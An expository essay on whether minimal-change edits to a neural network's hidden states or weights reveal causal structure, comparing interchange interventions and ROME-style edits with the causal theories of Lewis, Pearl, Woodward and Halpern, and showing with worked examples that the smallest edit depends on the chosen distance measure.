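# Minimal-Change Edits to Neural Representations as a Test of Causal Structure

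## What is a minimal-change edit, and what is it meant to show?

A minimal-change edit is the smallest change to a neural network's internals that makes it produce a chosen output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, use these edits as experiments. They change some of the numbers a network computes between input and output, or a few of the numbers it learned in training, and check whether the output changes as intended. For example, if a very small change makes a language model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, this might suggest that the changed numbers stored the tower's location, but it does not prove it.

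The conclusion goes well beyond the observation, though the temptation to draw it is reasonable, since changing many things at once would leave unclear which of them mattered. To see how far beyond it goes, we first need to know what can be edited inside a network.

### Hidden states, layers and weights

Most of these experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into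 probabilities.

Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions: a head reads from the hidden state of one token and writes to that of another. The second part is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which treats every position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the MLP's neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries of all these matrices are the network's weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one input to the next, whereas the hidden states are new for every input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the usual division of labour, in which heads route information and MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. In slightly simpler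 notation than theirs, a layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the hidden state that enters the layer and h″ the one that leaves it. (Attn also takes in the hidden states at other positions, and the formulas omit a rescaling step.)

The plus signs matter for editing because they mean that each part of a layer adds to the hidden state rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Whatever a layer adds remains in the stream until a later layer removes it. An experimenter who adds a vector to the stream is therefore doing what a head or an MLP does, and later layers will read the addition along with everything else. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole stream,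 together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. The individual entries of a residual-stream state therefore need not mean anything on their own, so researchers often look for directions instead, which are weighted combinations of entries.

There are many places to look, even in a fairly small model. Alpaca-7B, the model edited in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025), has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads, and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

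### Editing one run and editing the weights

To edit a hidden state, the researcher runs the network up to some layer, replaces the hidden state h at some position with h + d, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. The weights don't change, so the edit affects only that run.

An edit to the weights is permanent. It replaces a matrix W with W + ΔW, and every later input passes through the new matrix. The best-known example is ROME, a method for rewriting facts. As Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe it, ROME takes a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and a false completion, and changes the second matrix of one MLP so that the model gives the false completion. The change has rank one, which means that it is the product of a single column b and a single row aᵀ. If o is the vector that the matrix receives, then

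(W + b aᵀ) o = W o + (a · o) b.

The right-hand side is the old output plus a multiple of the fixed vector b. A rank-one change to the weights is therefore equivalent to editing the hidden state on every run, with a strength, a · o, that depends on the input. Wang and Veitch use the same identity to translate between the two kinds of edit. The identity also shows how a permanent edit can be specific. If a is nearly perpendicular to the vectors that unrelated inputs produce, the edit barely changes the hidden state on those inputs. This condition has to be checked on those inputs, which is unnecessary for an edit confined to one run.

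Studies of hidden states and studies of weights can examine the same parts of the network. *Weight Patching* (2026), for instance, uses attention heads and individual MLP neurons as its units for both.

### The smallest change as an optimisation problem

Write f for the part of the network that comes after the hidden state h, so that f(h) is the ordinary output, and write t for the output that the researcher wants. The minimal-change edit is the solution d of

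minimise c(d) subject to f(h + d) = t

where c is a measure of size, most simply the length of d. For a weight edit the unknown is ΔW instead of d. With a language model, the condition usually comes down to making t the most probable next token. In practice it is often easier to drop the strict condition and minimise a sum, L(f(h + d), t) + λ c(d), in which L penalises outputs far from the target and the number λ sets the price of a large edit. Since f is not linear, a search of this kind may settle on a change that is merely smaller than its near neighbours.

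Before the search begins, the researcher chooses the target, the measure c, and the site, which is the place where d may differ from zero. The site might be a full hidden state, the output of one head, a single neuron or a direction. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys these options and the reasons for preferring one to another. The optimisation finds the smallest change at the chosen site and does not compare that site with others.

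### Causal variables and interchange interventions

What would it mean for an edit to have changed the right thing? Take a network that only has to decide between "is" and "are". After "The key to the cabinets" it should output "is", and after "The keys to the cabinet" it should output "are". In both phrases the nearest noun has the wrong number, so the network has to keep track of the subject. One might suppose that it works like this:

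subject → N (singular or plural) → verb

This diagram is a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each from the others. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an intervention, in the basic sense, as replacing a variable's rule with a constant. For example, if we intervene by setting N to "plural" regardless of the subject, the model outputs "are" even for "The key to the cabinets". The network is also a causal model, with an enormous number of variables, and an edit to a hidden state is an intervention on it. N is a causal variable of the network if the network encodes N somewhere and uses that encoding to choose the verb.

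Causal abstraction is the relation that makes this precise. One pairs each variable of the simple model with some part of the network, and the simple model is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the paired parts always have matching results. The usual test is the interchange intervention, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, set out as a general method. The network processes a base input, "The key to the cabinets", and a source input, "The keys to the cabinet". The experimenter then runs the base again, but at the site paired with N puts in the values that the network computed for the source. If the exchange covers the entire hidden state at the site, it is whole-state patching. The hypothesis predicts the output "are", and more generally it predicts that

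model(base, with N from source) = network(base, with h from source)

for every pair of inputs. (Many papers call such an experiment activation patching, but Geiger and colleagues note in 2025 that others use that name for quite different interventions, such as setting a hidden state to zero.)

A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates a good test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third. On the base input 1, 3, 5 it outputs 9, and on the source input 4, 5, 6 it outputs 15. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the intermediate sum in the base run with the one from the source run, 4 + 5 = 9, should change the output to 9 + 5 = 14, which matches neither original output. A network that outputs 14 has combined the source's intermediate sum with the base's third number, as the hypothesis requires.

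In the test with "is" and "are", the predicted output is the same as the source's own output, so this test is weaker than one in which the network's output also depends on tense. If the base is "Yesterday the key" ("was") and the source is "Today the keys" ("are"), changing only the base's number to match the source's should give "were".

One exchange is not enough to show that a simple model is an abstraction of a network. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that looks at two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Each of the four places holds one of three shapes, so there are 81 possible inputs. The simple model has two intermediate variables, one for each pair. Taking one input and fixing both variables to their values from two source inputs gives 81³, or 531,441, possible exchanges. The abstraction is exact only if the network and the model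 give the same output on all of these and on every exchange that fixes a single variable. For trained networks, researchers usually report the proportion of exchanges on which the two outputs match, called interchange intervention accuracy.

Whole-state patching is also an edit in the sense of the optimisation problem. Its d is the difference between two hidden states that the network itself produced, which is a natural change when the inputs differ in the variable of interest. If that d yields the target output, it is a candidate in the search for the smallest change, so the minimal-change edit can be no larger than the natural change and will often be smaller. However, the optimisation does not require h + d to resemble any hidden state that the network would compute on an ordinary input. Geiger and colleagues point out, for edits in general, that if a set of interchange interventions comes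 out as predicted, the experimenter can control the network through the site. They add that controlling a network by editing it does not imply that the interchange interventions would come out as predicted.

### From a successful edit to a claim about the network

Editing became popular in interpretability because it intervenes on the network, which the older method, probing, does not. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as grammatical number, from the hidden states. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no causal role. Mueller and colleagues trace the shift towards editing to 2017 and 2018, when researchers began to manipulate neurons directly. One group in 2018 trained a probe and then used its gradients, the directions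 in which its output changed fastest, to modify the network's activations.

Since then, editing has become a standard way to confirm localization, the claim that particular layers, heads, neurons or directions carry a behaviour or a fact. Hase and colleagues list fourteen works that validate a localization by editing the suggested components or directions. In one, the researchers amplified or suppressed the "knowledge neurons" they had linked to a fact, and checked that the model expressed the fact more or less strongly. Wang and Veitch cite seventeen works that fit a common template, in which researchers find a candidate location with a heuristic, collect the hidden states there, edit them, and count the expected change in behaviour as support for the location. The lists are somewhat mixed, since the seventeen include the 2021 paper on interchange interventions, which tests for an equality,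 a far more demanding condition than a change in the expected direction. An edit in this literature may be small only in that it touches few components, without anyone having looked for the smallest edit.

Spelled out, the inference from a minimal-change edit runs roughly as follows.

1. The edit changed the output as intended.
2. It was the smallest edit that did so.
3. So it changed little else.
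4. So what it changed is the causal variable behind the output.

Step 1 is a measurement and the least doubtful of the four steps, although "as intended" can be read narrowly or broadly. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also give directions to Rome when someone asks the way to the tower. If such consequences don't change along with the edited fact, the edit changed a sentence but perhaps not the fact, which is also a problem for step 4.

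Step 2 has no definite meaning until one has said by which measure the edit is the smallest.

Step 3 follows from step 2 only if we also assume that a change measured as small has few effects. The smallest input changes that alter a network's output are often misleading, which is a reason for caution. Even the smallest sufficient change inside the network might be too broad and affect other behaviours as well as the intended one.

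Most of the difficulty lies in step 4, which needs a reason to expect that the smallest change will find a cause. When the edit is to the weights, its success may not show where the network stores the fact. Many other edits might have had the same effect, so the edited variable may not be the only causal one. The edit might also work by a route that the network never takes by itself, in which case the experimenter introduced the cause. These doubts have to be weighed against any cases in which a small edit did pick out a variable that the network uses.

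### Sufficient, necessary, privileged, encoding

People draw at least four different conclusions from a successful edit, and the word "localized" can stand for any of them.

The weakest claim is that the site is sufficient, meaning that changing it is enough to change the behaviour. This nearly restates the result. It is also weaker than sufficiency as Barez and colleagues define it, which requires the behaviour to occur when *only* the component in question is active. In an ordinary edit, the rest of the network is also active and may contribute most to the behaviour.

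Ablation tests whether the site is necessary, meaning that the behaviour disappears without it. It removes the component's contribution or replaces it with something uninformative. A successful edit does not establish necessity. Suppose two heads both carry the subject's number, and a strong enough signal from either determines the verb's form. Editing either head could then turn "is" into "are", yet removing one of them would change nothing. As Geiger and colleagues remark, ablation can establish that a network uses a concept, but it does not characterise how.

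An edit at one site cannot show that the site is privileged, meaning better than the alternatives, because it doesn't compare that site with any others. Hase and colleagues argue more generally that using edits to validate a localization does not, on its own, show that editing succeeds in proportion to the strength of the localization, that the component was the best one to edit, or that the same change was unavailable elsewhere in the network. When they compared layers, the place where a standard method located a fact did not predict where an edit would succeed. Wang and Veitch found that well-chosen edits at random heads could do as well as edits at the supposedly special ones, and they describe a range of things that localization might mean. The weakest claim is that an edit at this location can modify the behaviour, and a successful edit is trivially evidence for that. The strongest is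 that the location is unique or at least necessary, and someone who hoped to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would need this stronger claim.

The final conclusion is that the site encodes the named concept, so the edit changed the model's representation of number, truthfulness, or the location of the Eiffel Tower. This is a claim about a causal variable, so it needs support from the full pattern of interventions that causal abstraction requires. Barez and colleagues caution that even a direction that reliably steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

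An edit can support some of the four conclusions without supporting the others. The next token depends only on the hidden state at the last position after the last layer, so that state is both sufficient and necessary for everything the network outputs, and patching the whole state will turn "is" into "are" every time. This does not show that the network computes the subject's number there. The state also encodes more than number. If the final hidden state from "Today the keys" replaces the one from "Yesterday the key", the network outputs "are", whereas patching a site that encoded only number would have produced "were".

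## Why would anyone expect the smallest change to find a cause?

The expectation probably comes from a preference for small changes in theories of causation. To find out whether lightning caused a forest fire, we imagine the same forest on the same dry day without the lightning, and we don't add rain. Altering as little of a network as possible looks like the same kind of comparison. But the theories differ in what they keep small, and none of the main ones minimises the length of d, which is what a search for the smallest edit usually minimises.

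### The closest possible worlds

*Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979) defends the account of counterfactuals that most philosophers start from. A counterfactual is a statement of the form "if A had happened, C would have happened". It is true if some possible world where A and C both hold is more similar to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not. Causation is then a chain of events, each of which depends counterfactually on the one before.

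The hard part is deciding what makes one world similar to another. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, given a working button. Yet a world in which the signal fades before it reaches the rockets resembles ours far more than a world in ruins does, so the account seems to make the statement false. In reply, Lewis worked out which similarities would have to count for the statement to be true. The closest world must match ours perfectly until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then a "tiny miracle" occurs (a few extra neurons fire in his brain), and the laws of nature hold afterward. This world is closest if we rank the considerations as follows, from most to least important.

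1. Avoid large, widespread breaches of natural law.
2. Make the region of perfect match as large as possible.
3. Avoid small, local breaches of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in matters of fact.

An edit to a hidden state is rather like the tiny miracle. The earlier layers are unchanged, the network's usual rule fails in one place, and the later layers run as normal. This holds for both whole-state patching and a very small change at the same site. The two differ mainly in approximate similarity, which ranks last among the similarity criteria.

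Lewis also thinks we should start from counterfactuals we know to be true and use them to discover which similarities matter. He warns against choosing a measure of similarity first and then using it to decide which counterfactuals are true. A researcher does this when they choose a measure c, find the smallest edit under c, and conclude that the edit shows what the output depends on.

The theory also did not originally require causes to be minimal, as Finkbeiner and Siber (2023) point out in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*. Closeness helps us evaluate a supposition but does not supply it. They also note that Lewis rejected the assumption that there is always a closest world, since in a continuous space there may only be an endless series of ever closer ones. If a model switches to "are" as soon as one score exceeds another, then for any edit that makes it switch, a slightly smaller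 edit also works. This matters little in practice because computers work at finite precision.

### Replacing one equation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl put equations in the place of possible worlds. His causal models have exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with its own equation. An intervention again replaces one variable's equation with a constant. Pearl writes it do(X = x), and all the other equations stay as they were, as Beckers sets out in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025). Pearl describes this as enforcing X = x "with minimal change of mechanisms", in a passage that von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, quote. Their own example has three equations:

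X := U₁

Y := X + U₂

Z := X + Y + U₃

We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the exogenous values must be U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1. To find out what would have happened if Y had been 3, we replace the second equation with Y := 3. X stays at 1, because nothing upstream of an intervention changes, and Z becomes 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If we set Y to 300 instead, Z becomes 300. In Pearl's sense, the second intervention is no larger than the first, because each replaces one equation.

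A network fits this scheme well. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the input as exogenous, the hidden states as endogenous and the layers as the equations. Adding a fixed vector d is a "soft" intervention, since h + d still depends on the earlier layers. The length of d is irrelevant to this scheme. The number of variables that an edit disturbs matters, but it depends on how we define the model, because a hidden state can count as one variable or as 4,096.

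### Reaching the outcome by only one route

The philosopher James Woodward sets out conditions that a manipulation of A must meet to show that A causes B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes such a manipulation as a "surgical" change in A, after which B changes, if at all, only through A. Roughly, the intervention alone must fix A, overriding its usual causes; it must affect B only through A; and it must not be correlated with anything else that affects B.

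Two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show how an intervention can wrongly suggest a cause. In the first, an experimenter looks up the air pressure and sets a barometer's dial to match. The dial then predicts storms without causing them, because its setting is correlated with the pressure. In the second, an experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing, but being treated makes them feel better. An intervention like this, which affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the drug, is called fat-handed.

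Whether an edit is fat-handed depends on which variable we say it changed. If an edit to the vector h changes both the subject's number and the tense, it can be a perfect intervention on h but a fat-handed one on number. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the related point that ablating a node in a distributed network affects more than the function we associate with that node.

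Minimising the size of an edit does not remove this problem. The search selects d because it produces the target output, so it favours small edits that change the output by any route. Minimising size also can't fix a badly chosen variable. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* gives the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of different kinds of cholesterol. Raising the total to a given level can affect heart disease differently depending on which kind we raise, so "the effect of total cholesterol" has no single value. "Make the hidden state more truthful" may be ambiguous in the same way. The smallest edit is one way of doing it, but it is chosen for its size, which has nothing to do with truthfulness.

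### Leaving out superfluous variables

The theory with an explicit minimality condition is Halpern and Pearl's, from *Causes and Explanations*. It defines actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event, such as this fire, as opposed to what causes fires in general. In the simplified version that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes, X = x is an actual cause of an event if three conditions hold:

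1. X = x and the event both happened.
2. There is some other value x′ such that, with X set to x′, the event would not have happened. In this test we may hold other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No proper subset of the variables in X meets the first two conditions.

The second sentence of condition 2 handles cases like this one. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails a plain "but for" test even though it broke the bottle. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives.

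Condition 3 removes whole variables that make no difference. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. Condition 3 is the only condition that resembles a search for the smallest edit, but it doesn't limit how far x′ is from x, and condition 2 allows x′ to be any possible value of X.

The smallest set that makes a difference may still have several members. In another of Halpern's examples, an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes the same dry forest. If either is enough to burn it down, the forest still burns without the other, so the cause is both together and each is only part of it. The earlier example of two attention heads that both carry the subject's number has the same structure.

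### A small change to the wrong variable

We can see the difference between removing variables and shrinking numbers in a made-up network that chooses between "is" and "are". It has three variables:

S = 10 if the subject is plural, 0 if it is singular

R = 0.1 if the most recent noun is plural, 0 if it is singular

V = "are" if S + 50R is at least 7, otherwise "is"

This network always gets the verb right. The sum is 0 or 5 with a singular subject and 10 or 15 with a plural one, so R never changes the verb.

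After "The key to the cabinets", S is 0, R is 0.1 and the sum is 5, so the network outputs "is". The sum would have to rise by 2 for the network to output "are". We could raise S by 2, or raise R by only 0.04, to 0.14. If both may change, the edit with the smallest Euclidean length still raises R by about 0.04 and S by only 0.0008. Someone who took the smallest edit to reveal the cause would conclude that the network matches its verb to the nearest noun, a mistake the network doesn't make.

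By Halpern's definition, S = 0 caused the output "is", because the output would have been "are" if S had taken its other value, 10. R = 0.1 was not a cause, because R's other value, 0, also gives "is". Interchange interventions give the same result, since they only set R to 0 or 0.1.

This verdict depends on the list of possible values. If the model allowed R to be any real number, R = 0.1 would be a cause too, because 0.14 would then be one of the alternatives. So a successful edit to a single variable always shows that the variable is a cause in a model that allows the edited value. But the network may never produce that value, and an unrestricted search doesn't check whether it does.

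The result also depends on the units. Suppose the network stores the number of the recent noun as 10 instead of 0.1 and multiplies it by 0.5 instead of 50. Its output is the same for every phrase, but now R has to rise by 4 and S by only 2. The smallest edit to one variable therefore changes S, which is the right answer.

### Changing the past instead of the laws

A counterfactual can also be read by backtracking, which means reasoning from the supposition back to its causes. In an example that Lewis borrows, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would presumably refuse. Backtracking leads to the opposite conclusion. Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepts that backtracking is sometimes legitimate but excludes it from his analysis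 of causation.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues formalise backtracking, in which all the equations stay in force and the exogenous variables change instead, preferably by as little as possible. Suppose we had *observed* Y = 3 in their three-equation example. Since Y is still X + U₂, at least one of X and U₂ must be larger than before. If only U₂ changed, X is 1 and Z is 3, as with the intervention. If only X changed, X is 2 and Z is 4. A squared-distance penalty that treats U₁ and U₂ alike gives X = 1.5 and Z = 3.5. Penalising changes to one of them more heavily shifts the change towards the other, so the answer depends largely on how distance is measured. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, illustrate the contrast with a student who missed a revision class and failed the exam. Whether the student would have passed if *forced* to attend is a different question from whether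 they would have passed if *observed* to attend, since a student who attends voluntarily may differ in other ways.

A search for the nearest input that changes a network's output is closer to backtracking. Only the input differs, while the weights stay the same and every layer computes as usual. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that a change to an exogenous variable does not count as an intervention. Such searches produce counterfactual explanations of model decisions, such as the smallest rise in income that would have secured an applicant a loan, though the original method holds the applicant's other features fixed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues remark that this method therefore neither backtracks nor intervenes when read as an account of the applicant's finances.

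Backtracking cannot reveal causal structure. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models whose variables take the same values under all exogenous conditions have the same backtracking counterfactuals. If X and Y are always equal, X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or something else may cause both, and the backtracking counterfactuals are the same in each case. Similarly, two networks that give the same output on every input have the same nearest inputs, however different they are inside.

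A minimal-change edit to a hidden state has features of both intervention and backtracking. It intervenes by overriding the network's rule at the site, and the result shows what the later layers do with h + d. But the researcher finds d by starting from the desired output and working back to the nearest state that would produce it, and which state is nearest depends on the measure of distance, as in backtracking. This similarity may be part of why the method seems natural. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a counterfactual event, and mostly did not when asked about its effects.

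### What a smaller edit rules out

The best argument for small edits is that they leave fewer rival explanations of their effects. Patching a whole hidden state from "Today the keys" into "Yesterday the key" can carry over tense as well as number, so if the verb becomes plural, either might be responsible. If patching a single direction within that state also makes the verb plural, then nothing outside that direction had to change, and every explanation that relies on such a change is wrong.

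This argument is sound, and it applies condition 3 of the Halpern-Pearl definition. However, it holds only when the larger edit contains the smaller one. Finkbeiner and Siber observe that many accounts of causation compare changes by whether one set includes the other, and treat them as incomparable if neither does. But any two edits can be ranked by length, even if they have nothing in common. Raising R by 0.04 is a smaller change than raising S by 2, but that doesn't rule out an explanation that involves S.

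Short edits do have one advantage of their own. Let g be some other quantity that the network computes from h, and suppose g changes by at most K for each unit of distance. Then

|g(h + d) − g(h)| ≤ K‖d‖

and a short enough d guarantees a small side effect. How much this is worth depends on K. The edit succeeded because the output responded strongly to a short d, so at least one quantity in the network has a large K, and others may too.

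### Which claims an intervention supports

In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask more broadly what researchers can claim from experiments on networks. They apply Pearl's three levels of causal questions (association, intervention and counterfactual) to a model that refuses harmful requests. If a hidden state predicts refusal, researchers may claim that refusal can be decoded from it. If replacing the hidden state changes how often the model refuses, they may claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks. The counterfactual question is which change to the hidden state would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. A minimal-change edit answers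 this kind of question, and the answer holds only for that run unless a structural model justifies extending it.

On this view, too, activation patching shows that a component is sufficient, but not that it is necessary or unique. A vector that reliably steers a model towards refusal is a "control handle". Joshi and colleagues would call it a variable that the model uses only if it also worked on other kinds of input, affected little else, and combined with the rest of the computation as a causal abstraction predicts. They also examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Much of this mismatch depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute it to the field's unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

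They may be too pessimistic about counterfactuals when they call them largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient on the same day, but a researcher can run a network twice on the same input, with and without a given head. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* notes that once the input and the intervention are fixed, so is everything else, and Beckers counts AI systems among the cases where we can have a complete causal model, because we built them. We can therefore check whether removing the head would have changed a particular output. It is much harder to find out what the model would have output if it had taken a request to be harmful, because we would already have to know which part of the hidden state represents harmfulness to run that experiment.

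## Smallest by which measure?

In the made-up network that chose between "is" and "are", which variable the smallest edit changed depended on the units in which the network stored the two variables. Any search for a minimal-change edit has this problem because it needs a measure of size, and the usual measures identify different edits as smallest, even for a single output that depends linearly on the hidden state.

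### Three smallest edits

Let the output be z = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, for instance the score of "are" minus the score of "is". If h has more than one coordinate, infinitely many edits d raise z by t, since any d with w · d = t does so.

Suppose we measure size by Euclidean length. Among all edits of a given length, the one that points along w raises z the most, by |w| times its length. It therefore needs a length of t/|w|, and the smallest edit is

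d = t w / |w|².

The direction of w is the readout direction.

Suppose we instead measure an edit's size by adding up the absolute changes to the coordinates. Changing a coordinate by one unit moves z by that coordinate's weight, so the smallest edit changes only the coordinate with the largest weight. If that is coordinate k, the edit changes it by t/wₖ.

A third measure takes account of how much hidden states ordinarily vary. Let S be the covariance matrix of the states that the network produces on ordinary inputs. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries show how far pairs of coordinates rise and fall together. The covariance-weighted length of d is √(d · S⁻¹d). If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this means expressing each change in standard deviations before taking the Euclidean length, so a change to a coordinate that hardly ever varies counts as large.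 At the minimum, the gradient of ½ d · S⁻¹d, which is S⁻¹d, must be a multiple of w. So d is a multiple of Sw, and the condition w · d = t tells us which multiple:

d = t S w / (w · S w).

Take w = (1, 2), t = 1 and S = diag(1, 0.01). The second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the output is twice as sensitive to it as to the first. Suppose also that the natural change is (1, 0), so that when the variable of interest changes, the first coordinate rises by 1 and the second stays the same.

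| | d | Euclidean length | Sum of absolute changes | Covariance-weighted length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in Euclidean length | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.447 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Smallest in summed change | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Smallest in covariance-weighted length | (0.962, 0.019) | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Natural change | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four changes raise z by exactly 1, but only the covariance-weighted edit comes close to the natural change. The Euclidean edit moves the second coordinate by four standard deviations. The edit with the smallest summed change doesn't change the first coordinate, so anyone who used that edit to locate the variable would pick a coordinate that doesn't carry it.

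### The same network in different units

Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 changes the weights to (1, 0.2) but leaves z the same for every input. The Euclidean edit is now (1, 0.2)/1.04, or about (0.962, 0.192). In the old units this is (0.962, 0.019), which is the covariance-weighted edit. The two edits match because both coordinates now have a variance of 1.

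The covariance-weighted edit doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. If an invertible matrix A turns every state h into Ah, then w becomes A⁻ᵀw (A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse), S becomes ASAᵀ, and the edit d becomes Ad, which is the same edit in the new coordinates.

With the right choice of A, we can make *any* successful edit the shortest one. If w · d = t, there is always a positive-definite matrix M for which Mw = d/t, and d is then the smallest edit under the measure √(d · M⁻¹d). So if we call an edit the smallest without naming a measure, we have said only that it worked. Interchange interventions don't have this problem, because they copy a state from another run, and the output is the same whichever units the network uses.

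Trained networks have some of this freedom too. If a neuron applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, we can multiply its incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the output. Attention heads allow more freedom. A head computes how much weight to give each position from dot products between vectors called queries and keys. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix Λ, and all keys by Λ⁻ᵀ, preserves every dot product while changing the lengths and angles of the keys. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, if two models assign the same probabilities, an invertible linear map takes the final states of one to those of the other, but the probabilities do not determine which map. *Representational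 Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that Euclidean geometry is not canonical for neural representations.

The residual stream allows fewer changes of coordinates than queries and keys do. Most transformers rescale the state to a standard size before a layer uses it, and an uneven stretch would interfere with that step, whereas a rotation preserves all lengths. Euclidean length is therefore better defined in the residual stream. Even so, the shortest edit need not follow the natural change, as the worked example shows without any change of units.

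Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the actual network. They reply that this fact is specific to those weights and the procedure that produced them, so a researcher who wants to claim more should show that it holds across random seeds and training runs.

### Reading a variable out and moving it

Neuroscientists met the same difficulty when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and assumed that large weights showed where the brain carried a signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the mistake with two measurement channels. Channel 1 picks up the signal plus a heartbeat, and channel 2 picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract channel 2 from channel 1, so the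 weight vector is w = (1, −1). Channel 2 gets as much weight as channel 1 although it contains no signal. Haufe and colleagues call w a *filter*, which extracts the signal, and (1, 0) an *activation pattern*, which shows how the signal appears in the data.

A network may need filters for the same reason. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state holds a variable plus interference from other features, and a second holds the interference alone. If later layers subtract the second from the first, the smallest Euclidean edit that raises the result by 1 is (0.5, −0.5). Half of its effect comes from lowering the second coordinate, which then misrepresents the interference. The natural change when the variable rises by 1 is (1, 0), which leaves the second coordinate accurate.

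Haufe and colleagues prove a formula that converts filters into patterns. For a single output, the pattern is S w / (w · S w), which equals the covariance-weighted edit for t = 1. This pattern is (1, 0) in the heartbeat example. They also construct a case with the same filter as our worked example, (1, 2). Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition, channel 2 alone has 0.04, and the filter reaches 0.92 by using channel 2 to cancel noise. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0). The filter and pattern point the same way only if S w is a multiple of w, for instance if the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable.

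Filters and patterns also behave differently when the coordinates change. In the new units of the worked example, the edit (0.2, 0.4) becomes (0.2, 4), while the weights (1, 2) become (1, 0.2). Yao and colleagues prove that no rule turns readout weights into displacements consistently under all such changes unless one first chooses an inner product, a way of measuring lengths and angles. When researchers add a probe's weight vector to a hidden state, as they often do, they are choosing the Euclidean inner product.

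Weighting by covariance is not always right, because the weighted edit also changes whatever happens to vary along with the output. Haufe and colleagues show that the formula for the pattern comes from predicting the data from the extracted signal by least squares. The covariance-weighted edit is therefore a linear estimate of the average difference between natural states whose outputs differ by t. Suppose one coordinate carries number, another carries tense, both have a variance of 1, and their correlation in the data is 0.8. If the output reads only number, so that w = (1, 0), the covariance-weighted edit for t = 1 is (1, 0.8), which changes the tense as well. The Euclidean edit is (1, 0), which correctly changes only number.

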